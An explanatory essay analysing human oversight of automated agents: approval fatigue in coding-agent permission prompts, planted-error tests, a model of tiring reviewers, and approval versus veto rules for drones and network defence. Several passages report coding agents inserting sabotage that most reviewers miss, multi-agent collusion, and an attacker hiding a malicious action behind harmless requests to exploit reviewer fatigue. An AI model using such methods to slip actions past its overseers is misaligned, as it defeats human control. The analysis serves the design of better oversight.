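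Long and colleagues cite another study that did test error detection. More than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94 per cent failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Minimal code review accounted for 67 per cent of the failures. Sabotage with a plausible cover story is harder to spot than an ordinary bug, so the 94 per cent figure may not apply to everyday mistakes.

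### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, an arrangement called management by consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of these requests. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

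Careful and careless reviewers can both approve 97 per cent of requests, so the approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. One reviewer rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless requests. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 requests at random, all of which happen to be harmless. Both approve 97 per cent. A perfect reviewer would reject only the ten dangerous requests and approve 99 per cent.

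Anthropic's other usage data are suggestive but have the same weakness. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do disagree with it when they read its proposals. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and people may reject one because they have changed their minds. About half of active users of the command-line version had set up rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate therefore leaves out everything that users had allowed in advance.

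To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

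This is much better evidence of careless review than the approval rate, because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. It is less conclusive about fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent therefore compares different people, and those who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, the early catch rate was so low that fatigue can explain only a small part of the problem. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful.

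Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. For commands this obviously dangerous, human review added very little. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

A person can contribute more when the danger depends on what the user wanted. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, the automated check missed 17 per cent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Somebody who asks an agent to "clean up" some work knows whether they meant it to delete the shared copy. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

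It also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Without constant requests, one person can run more agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking on them when necessary. The engineer goes back to manual review for work that affects other teams. This is a customer story published by the company that sells the product, but the number is similar to what the 14 developers at Microsoft reported.

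### Losing the skill to supervise

Approval fatigue might pass with rest, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also does lasting damage to the skills it requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in.

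They argue, roughly, that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and gets more material than anybody could read. In their account, the person therefore relies on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations. Over time, the person does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge needed to see that an explanation is wrong. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce output that people approve easily.

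Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about shortcuts with research on experienced developers, who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They support their claim about loss of skill with studies of people who used AI over long periods, and with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising several agents, and weaker connectivity during a task does not show that someone has lost a skill. The evidence for damage to attention is therefore stronger than the evidence for lasting damage to skill. They also argue that the training loop is a risk, which is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it.

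They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan the person has to keep in mind. Another objection is that better tools would solve the problem. They agree that tools would help, but argue that tools can't prevent fatigue in long sessions or supply expertise the operator lacks. The ParallelPilot results fit this argument, since a tool that greatly improved awareness left people's sense of control about the same.

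The remedies they propose include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic did this once per person in its experiment. An employer could do it routinely and give reviewers a rest when they start to miss the errors, although this would mean monitoring staff at work.

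### A reviewer who tires

If each request makes the reviewer a little less reliable, asking for more approvals could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this effect. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity, and then gets worse:

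reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of requests so far − capacity)

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and it never falls below 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance then falls to 80 per cent by the 35th request, 60 per cent by the 45th and 20 per cent by the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled by hand. He classed 83 as dangerous, meaning that someone should approve or block them. If the guard sends all 125 to the reviewer, the last 61 get the minimum level of attention. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence, the reviewer would miss about 52 per cent of them. Turan's simulation gave 57 per cent, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

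If the guard sends the reviewer only 64 per cent of the actions, or 80, just 16 get the minimum level of attention. The guard lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer catches a larger share of the rest. In total, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions (42 per cent) get through, compared with 47 when the reviewer sees everything.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when all are sent |
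|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, an attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Suppose the guard sends 88 per cent of routine actions for review, and an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The reviewer has already seen 44 requests when the malicious one arrives, and has a 40 per cent chance of approving it. If the guard sends only 26 per cent of routine actions, the reviewer has seen 13 requests and is still fully reliable. The attacker would then need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer started to become less reliable.

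Turan assumed the fatigue and tested no human reviewers. As he acknowledges, the benefit of sending reviewers fewer actions follows from that assumption, so the model isn't evidence that the benefit occurs in practice. He also studied disagreement about which actions were risky, using language models playing three different characters as the reviewers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

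Some of the assumptions also affect the advice. In the model, the reviewer never recovers, although a real one could take a break. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without a miss, so within the model, hiring more people works better than sending fewer requests. The reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. The percentages in the table are therefore best taken as an illustration. The useful idea is that a request about a harmless action, even if the reviewer answers it correctly, uses attention that a later request may need.

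### When many agents share one overseer

Reid and colleagues list saturated oversight among the failures of systems with many agents. It occurs when the agents produce more to oversee than people can deal with in time. The queueing formulas describe the same limit for drones, but saturation can look different when the task is to approve requests. If each agent makes a request every half hour and a careful check takes two minutes, one person can keep up with at most 15 agents. With 60 agents, the same person can still answer every request by spending 30 seconds on each, but that is too little time for a careful check.

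When people stop checking requests carefully, the queue stays short and every agent keeps working. By contrast, a drone operator who falls behind leaves drones circling, which anyone can see on the map. To detect careless review of software agents' requests, a manager would have to time each review, or plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

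Agents that work together can be harder to supervise because problems may also arise from their interactions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. An operator who checks the agents one at a time could approve each agent's part of a harmful plan without seeing how the parts fit together. As with robots that depend on each other, the checking required can therefore grow faster than the number of agents.

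### Fermat's Last Theorem

One person has nonetheless directed dozens of software agents on a very large project. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher and dozens of agents finished the work in 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

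The researcher, Tianyi Peng, did very little steering. According to Anthropic, people's only mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that a small team started the run, so Peng may have had help, but people wrote no Lean except the theorem's one-line statement.

The result was too long to read. At 30 lines a minute, its 13 million lines would take about 7,200 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. Lean made reading them unnecessary because it checks every step of a proof and rejects any that does not follow from earlier steps and the basic axioms. It would therefore reject an agent's faulty argument, even a confidently worded one.

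The proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and nobody had to check these by hand either. If an agent proposed a false theorem, other agents could waste days trying to prove it, but they could not succeed. Agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before working on them, and caught several false ones early. A true but useless theorem would also waste time, but it would not make the final result wrong.

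A program compared the statement at the top of the proof with the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, to confirm that it was Fermat's theorem and not an easier one that resembled it. The proof also had to avoid extra assumptions and unproved placeholders, and it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic used two independent external checkers to guard against faults in the checking itself. In effect, people had to be sure about one line and a small set of trusted programs instead of 13 million lines.

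Coordination was harder to automate. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had developed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab involved, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could see which statements still needed a proof and work on them in parallel. Prove2Me helped coordinate dozens of agents, compared with three or four for ParallelPilot's planning screen, and Peng did not have to assign the tasks.

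Few other jobs are this easy to check. Reid and colleagues point out that even ordinary software is unusually easy to check, because programs can test its output and errors come to light quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the work. But tests are weaker than proofs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, without active human intervention. It could build the core of the Linux operating system. That is a demanding test, but a compiler can pass it and still mistranslate another program. Nobody has written down exactly what would count as correct for most software, whereas mathematicians had done so for Fermat's theorem.

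In November, Martin reported a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Their head start included a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first run. The 1,000 agents are not a fan-out, because nobody was dividing their attention among them.

Lean could verify the agents' proofs but could not detect whether an agent had tried to do something it shouldn't while working. Anthropic therefore kept each agent in an isolated environment without internet access. An automated check examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions afterwards.

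## Approval and veto as decisions come faster

No person could have read every command that the 1,000 proof-writing agents issued, so Anthropic left checking them to software. When a person reviews actions, the designer has to decide what happens to an action that nobody has answered. It waits under management by consent (approval), but goes ahead when the veto window closes under management by exception (veto). An operator with one slow drone answers nearly everything under either rule, but the choice matters more as decisions come faster and more of them go unanswered.

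### Experiments with a few drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) gave people one, two or four simulated drones and compared approval, veto and manual control in a search for targets. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, approval produced the highest performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the automation was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of drones grew, but more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

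This is probably because people who have to answer a proposal usually look at it first. The participants supervised at most four drones, so they had time to look. The experiment doesn't show that approval would still work better than veto if a new proposal came every second.

Even with four drones, the advantage of approval is uncertain. The 2007 review cites this experiment and a 2004 follow-up as evidence for approval, but Cummings and Mitchell report that the follow-up found no difference. They also object that both studies set a single level of automation for steering, navigation and the mission. Approving a route is a different job from approving a target, and the results can't show which decision benefited from requiring a person's approval.

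*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared approval with veto in another drone simulator. The participants were pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Reynolds found no significant differences between the two rules in performance, workload or situation awareness. This result doesn't support a large advantage for either rule, though it doesn't prove that they work equally well.

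In Dunlap's experiment with combat drones (2006), operators could accept, reject or replace the software's plan for each drone, but they came to accept the usually correct plans automatically and hit more non-targets. The 2007 review gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unclear. An operator who accepts everything stops no more errors than one who never uses a veto, and approval also delays every action until the operator clicks.

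The veto led to better overall performance in the four-drone experiment because the drones had to fire at each target within a set time. When the software fired by itself, an operator who was looking elsewhere could not make it miss a deadline. The experiment is weaker evidence about approval than it seems. Cummings and Mitchell treat the "active" group as the approval group, but its software only suggested changes to the schedule and never lined up a shot for the operator to approve.

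### Decisions that nobody reaches

At high speed, arithmetic matters more than these differences. Suppose an automated system makes 60 decisions a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. If the reviewer keeps to the 70 per cent limit on utilisation that Cummings and Guerlain proposed, then

reviews per minute = 60 × 0.7 / 20 = 2.1

One person therefore reviews 3.5 per cent of the decisions. Reviewing all of them takes 29 people on duty at once (60 / 2.1 = 28.6). Keeping 29 people on duty day and night takes about 120 employees working 40-hour weeks.

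The table shows an hour of this work with one reviewer, who picks decisions to check at random and never makes a mistake. One in a hundred of the agents' decisions is wrong.

| In one hour | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 126 | 126 |
| Wrong actions the reviewer stops | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 0 | 35 |
| Sound actions carried out | 125 | 3,564 |
| Sound actions still waiting | 3,439 | 0 |

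The reviewer does the same work and catches the same error in both columns. Approval prevents the other 35 errors only by stopping nearly everything. Few organisations would accept that, and most would press the reviewer to go faster. Answering all 60 requests a minute leaves one second for each, so approval fatigue would be almost certain and the system would behave much like one with a veto.

Which rule is better for the unreviewed actions depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does. If an action loses all its value by waiting, letting it proceed is worthwhile when

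harm of a wrong action / benefit of a sound one < (1 − error rate) / error rate

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 99, so the system should act by default unless a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as a sound one does good. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is nine. The formula favours the veto too much when an action can wait. For example, a software update installed tomorrow morning is worth nearly as much as one installed tonight.

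Two cases in the 2007 review fit this reasoning. The review describes a veto as potentially effective for shutting down a reactor in a time-critical emergency, but dangerous in military command, where the situation is much more uncertain. Software is more likely to be wrong about a missile's target, and an unnecessary launch can kill people, whereas an unnecessary reactor shutdown loses some electricity.

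### Reviews that finish too late

A veto also requires the reviewer to finish before the window closes. Suppose somebody else handles most of the decisions and this reviewer receives only 2.1 a minute. In the simple queue used earlier for drones, the share of reviews still unfinished after a given time is

share unfinished = e^(−time × (1 − utilisation) / review time)

For a 30-second window, the share of reviews still unfinished when the window closes is e^(−30 × 0.3 / 20) = e^(−0.45), or about 64 per cent. On average, 67 seconds pass between a request and its answer. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the share would be 57 per cent.

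In the formula, every request also stays in the queue until the reviewer has dealt with it. With a real veto, a request lapses once the action has gone ahead. If the reviewer drops it then, the requests behind it move up sooner. The last column of the table allows for this.

| Veto window | Unfinished if the reviewer starts at once | Unfinished in the simple queue | Unfinished if lapsed requests leave |
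|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| 30 seconds | 22% | 64% | 35% |
| 1 minute | 5% | 41% | 17% |
| 5 minutes | under 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |

At 30 seconds, somewhat more than a third of the actions go ahead without a completed review. The reviewer is busy only 46 per cent of the time, because lapsed requests need no more work.

Sharing the work reduces waiting. If all 29 reviewers take requests from one queue of 60 a minute, only about 4 per cent of requests have to wait for a reviewer. About 22 per cent of the answers still take more than 30 seconds, because some reviews are long. Shared work can also take time to coordinate. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same vehicles, but one operator seemed to have the advantage when tasks were similar or search areas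 overlapped, since a team then had to coordinate.

Twenty seconds is an assumption, and some reviews are much faster. Kenny and Fern tested a five-second veto window in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*. Six licensed pilots each flew one simulated drone in the busy airspace around Los Angeles, where a collision-warning system occasionally told them to climb or descend. In the veto condition, software prepared the altitude change, and the pilot could accept or reject it. If the pilot didn't respond within five seconds, the software made the change.

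| Average per pilot | Editing the route | Quick-entry panel | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 10.8 s | 12.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Warnings answered | 86% | 74% | 96% |
| Warnings followed | 74% | 64% | 90% |

People can therefore answer within a very short window when they have one drone and a simple yes-or-no question. At 3.45 seconds per answer, a reviewer who is busy 70 per cent of the time could handle 12 of the 60 decisions each minute, so five reviewers could handle all of them.

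Pilots might not catch wrong instructions, though. Kenny and Fern counted following the warning as success and did not measure whether pilots could recognise a bad instruction. They also note that slow answers may have raised the share of warnings followed, because the software followed the instruction itself when a pilot took too long to answer. Pilots rejected some changes, for instance because they did not expect a collision, but the results don't show whether they were right.

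Porat and colleagues' work more clearly shows the difference between noticing a problem and understanding it. Five experienced military operators monitored the engines and other systems of simulated drones. With a new display that marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, they took about five seconds to detect a fault, even with ten drones. Finding the fault's source took 13 minutes on average with the original display, and the new display did not reduce that time. A 30-second veto window may be long enough to see that something is wrong, but far too short to work out whether the software's proposed response is right.

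### Defending computer networks

Software that defends a computer network can isolate a machine, lock an account or block a connection as soon as it suspects an intruder. How long it can wait for a person's approval depends on the attack. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average time criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to others fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

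A reviewer who needs 20 seconds has ample time in the average case, but an investigation can easily take longer. In an illustrative company with 1,000 alerts a day and ten-minute investigations, one person at 70 per cent utilisation could deal with 4.2 alerts an hour, so ten people would have to be on duty around the clock. Even then, if each person worked from a separate queue, 42 per cent of the investigations would still be unfinished after 29 minutes. A ten-minute investigation would not help at all against a 27-second breakout.

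*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attacks in which one group breaks into a network and hands it over to another, which may then hold the victim's data to ransom. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. These figures come from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, where Kutscher works.

The 22 seconds cover the hand-off of access from one group of attackers to another, not the time an attacker needs to do serious damage. The hand-off is fast because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, but the second group still has to use them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

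The change still makes it riskier to put off minor alerts. Mandiant warns that they can very quickly turn into major compromises, and Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as high priority. That is sensible for each alert, but it means the same staff must answer more alerts quickly. If everything is urgent, reviewers can no longer let unimportant requests wait.

Other intruders are slow. Kutscher reports that the median time to detect an intrusion rose from 11 to 14 days. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers inside companies. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases. In the rest, a faster veto would not have helped until somebody or something raised an alert.

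For most office computers, the software should probably isolate the machine first and let a person reverse the decision. Even if nine isolations in ten are unnecessary, this is worthwhile if stopping a real intruder prevents more than nine times the harm that an unnecessary isolation causes. An employee may lose ten minutes, while an intruder who spreads could stop the whole company from working. The balance of harms is different for a hospital's medication records, where isolation itself could harm patients.

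*Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) disputes that automated attacks require AI defences. Its writer, Marcus Hutchins, in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files. He points out that automated attacks go back to a student's program in 1988. He argues that preventing them works better than trying to react at the same speed, and that the methods for doing so are well known and need no AI.

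The history supports the first part of the argument, since nobody could have approved a response to each copy of a self-spreading program. Prevention also reduces the number of urgent decisions. If office computers can't connect directly to each other, an intruder in one has fewer ways to reach the others, even when no reviewer is available.

But prevention can't remove every urgent decision. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting software flaws an average of seven days before a fix was available. Installing fixes promptly can't keep those attackers out, although dividing up the network may still contain them. Automated reaction is therefore still useful as a second defence, and it involves far fewer decisions if prevention works.

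### Defending against drones

With incoming drones, distance and speed set the veto window:

time for review = (detection distance − stopping distance) / drone speed − interceptor's flight time

Suppose radar detects a drone three kilometres away, flying towards the defenders at 50 metres a second. They have to stop it at least 500 metres away, and their interceptor needs ten seconds to reach it. The drone takes 50 seconds to cover the 2,500 metres to that limit, which leaves 40 seconds for human review. Patriot crews in 2003 had about 15 seconds.

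A reviewer who starts at once can finish within 40 seconds about 86 per cent of the time. But if 20 drones arrive together, the reviewer can review only about two in time. The other 18 reach their targets if the system needs approval to fire, whereas a system that fires unless vetoed shoots at all 18 without review. If one of the 20 is friendly and the reviewer picks at random, the reviewer has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching it in time.

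Better radar that detected the drones at six kilometres would give the reviewer 100 seconds, enough for five reviews. Fifteen drones would still go unreviewed, and a larger attack could offset the gain. The defenders could also add reviewers, but ten people who are idle until an attack starts would each have to understand the situation within seconds.

The error-rate formula is hard to apply here because the error rate can change suddenly. In open country at night, nearly every small drone coming from enemy territory may be hostile. Near an airfield where friendly drones are returning, a much larger share could be friendly. A veto rule that made sense an hour ago may therefore be wrong now, even with the same software and reviewer.

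### Ways to reduce the number of reviews

One remedy is to review only irreversible actions. If they make up one decision in a hundred, 0.6 reviews a minute at 20 seconds each would take 12 seconds a minute, or 20 per cent of one person's time, so one reviewer could examine them all. Even at this load, about 30 per cent of answers would take more than 30 seconds, mostly because some reviews are long. Irreversible actions should therefore wait for approval whenever waiting is possible.

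The other 59.4 decisions a minute go unchecked, and a mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it. The software may also misjudge what is reversible. If it mislabels one irreversible action in twenty, 1.8 an hour go ahead without review. Small reversible actions can also add up, as when software locks one suspicious account after another until nobody can work. A deleted file is recoverable only while a backup exists. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups deliberately attacked backups in 2025, and recommends keeping backups separate from the main network's accounts and in a form that nobody can alter. Against incoming drones, reviewing only irreversible actions saves the reviewer almost no work, because every shot is irreversible.

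People can instead approve rules in advance. An organisation might let software isolate, without asking, any office laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files. For one person to manage the remaining reviews, the rules would have to cover at least 96.5 per cent of decisions. If they covered 95 per cent, three decisions a minute would remain, and reviewing them would take the full minute, leaving no slack. Approving rules in advance gives people time to debate and test them, which they don't have during an attack.

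But nobody then checks whether a particular case fits the rule's purpose. At this speed, a rule that is wrong in one case in a thousand causes 3.6 wrong actions an hour. For example, an approved backup program may also encrypt hundreds of files, and a system that fires at any drone sending no friendly signal will fire at a friendly drone with a broken transmitter. Hutchins's preventive measures avoid some of this difficulty, because nobody has to judge who is using a connection that doesn't exist.

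Batching means reviewing a group of similar decisions as one. If decisions arrive once a second and each group takes 20 seconds to review, one reviewer can keep up as long as each group contains at least 29 decisions. Reviewing groups of 30 takes 40 seconds of every minute. But each group also takes about 30 seconds to fill, so its first decisions would reach the end of a 30-second veto window before the review began. Batching is therefore better suited to approving work that can wait. The reviewer also has only two-thirds of a second for each decision, which is enough to judge what the group has in common but not to find an exception.

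When decisions arrive together, the delay disappears. A commander could judge in 20 seconds that twenty drones on the same course are an attack, and approve fire against all of them. That is much better than reviewing two and guessing about the rest, unless a friendly drone is among them.

Of the remedies considered here, automated screening does the most to direct a person's attention to errors, by choosing which decisions the person sees. Suppose a checker flags 89 per cent of the wrong decisions, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked, and also 2 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewer then gets 1.7 requests a minute, a utilisation of 57 per cent. These requests include 32 of the 36 wrong decisions each hour. A random sample of the same size would include about one.

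The gain depends on the checker raising few false alarms. If it flagged more than about 2.6 per cent of sound decisions, the reviewer would exceed the 70 per cent limit. The gain also depends on the reviewer reading carefully, since most flagged requests would still be sound. A reviewer who rejected only 14 per cent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop just four or five of the 32. Nobody would see the four wrong decisions an hour that the checker misses, and an attacker who learns what it overlooks could make that number much larger.

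The last remedy is to let the operator halt the whole fleet. This takes one decision however many agents there are, and the operator doesn't need to know what caused the problem. If finding the cause takes 13 minutes, as it did for Porat and colleagues' operators, a system making 60 decisions a minute would otherwise carry out 780 more actions in that time.

The operator still has to notice that something is wrong. In the same study, operators took about three minutes on average to notice that a drone had left its route, long enough for 180 actions here. A single wrong target in an otherwise normal hour would probably never lead to a halt. Stopping also has to be safe. A missile can't pause in flight, a defence that stops firing lets the attackers through, and Waymo's stationary cars blocked other traffic during the San Francisco blackout. Because a full halt also stops thousands of correct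 actions an hour, an operator may hesitate too long. Operators can act on a suspicion more easily if they can stop one kind of action or one part of the fleet.

### The value of a veto that people rarely use

A veto can be worthwhile even with 3.5 per cent coverage, because the number of times people use it is a poor measure of its value. If the reviewer in the earlier example costs $60 an hour and stops 1.26 wrong actions in that time, the veto pays for itself when a wrong action costs more than about $48 on average. It may not be worth the money for locked accounts, but for missiles, one correct veto in several years could be enough to justify the expense.

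A person may also have information that the software lacks. In the four-drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, only the operator could act on a message from headquarters withdrawing a target. A veto could also be useful to a reviewer who learns by phone that a friendly aircraft is returning early, even if that reviewer has agreed with the previous thousand decisions.

Kenny and Fern likewise concluded that operators should keep the power to override automation, but their reason was weak. They wrote that workload was lower with a veto than with full automation, yet in their results time pressure was rated higher with a veto (4.4 against 3.9 out of 10) and physical demand only slightly lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. A better reason to keep the veto is that a person might stop errors.

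Occasional reviews can also reveal a failure that affects many actions. A person who reviews 21 randomly chosen decisions in ten minutes has about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least two errors if 1 per cent of the system's decisions are wrong, and a 64 per cent chance if the error rate jumps to 10 per cent. An operator who halted the fleet after finding two errors in ten minutes would catch most such failures fairly soon, with about one false alarm every nine hours. The system would still have carried out roughly 60 wrong actions in the first ten minutes.

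This works only if the reviewer can recognise errors and chooses at least some decisions at random. A reviewer who sees only what the automated checker flags can't tell when the checker has started to miss more errors. If the reviewer spends some time on unflagged decisions, the reviewer stops fewer known risks, but in this arrangement that's the only way to find out what the checker lets through.

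A rarely used veto does the most harm when an organisation treats it as proof that a person controls every action. Managers may then give the system more dangerous work, or blame the reviewer for an action that went ahead because nobody answered within 30 seconds. They can guard against this by recording how many actions somebody reviewed beforehand, how many went ahead unanswered, and how many errors planted as a test the reviewer stopped.
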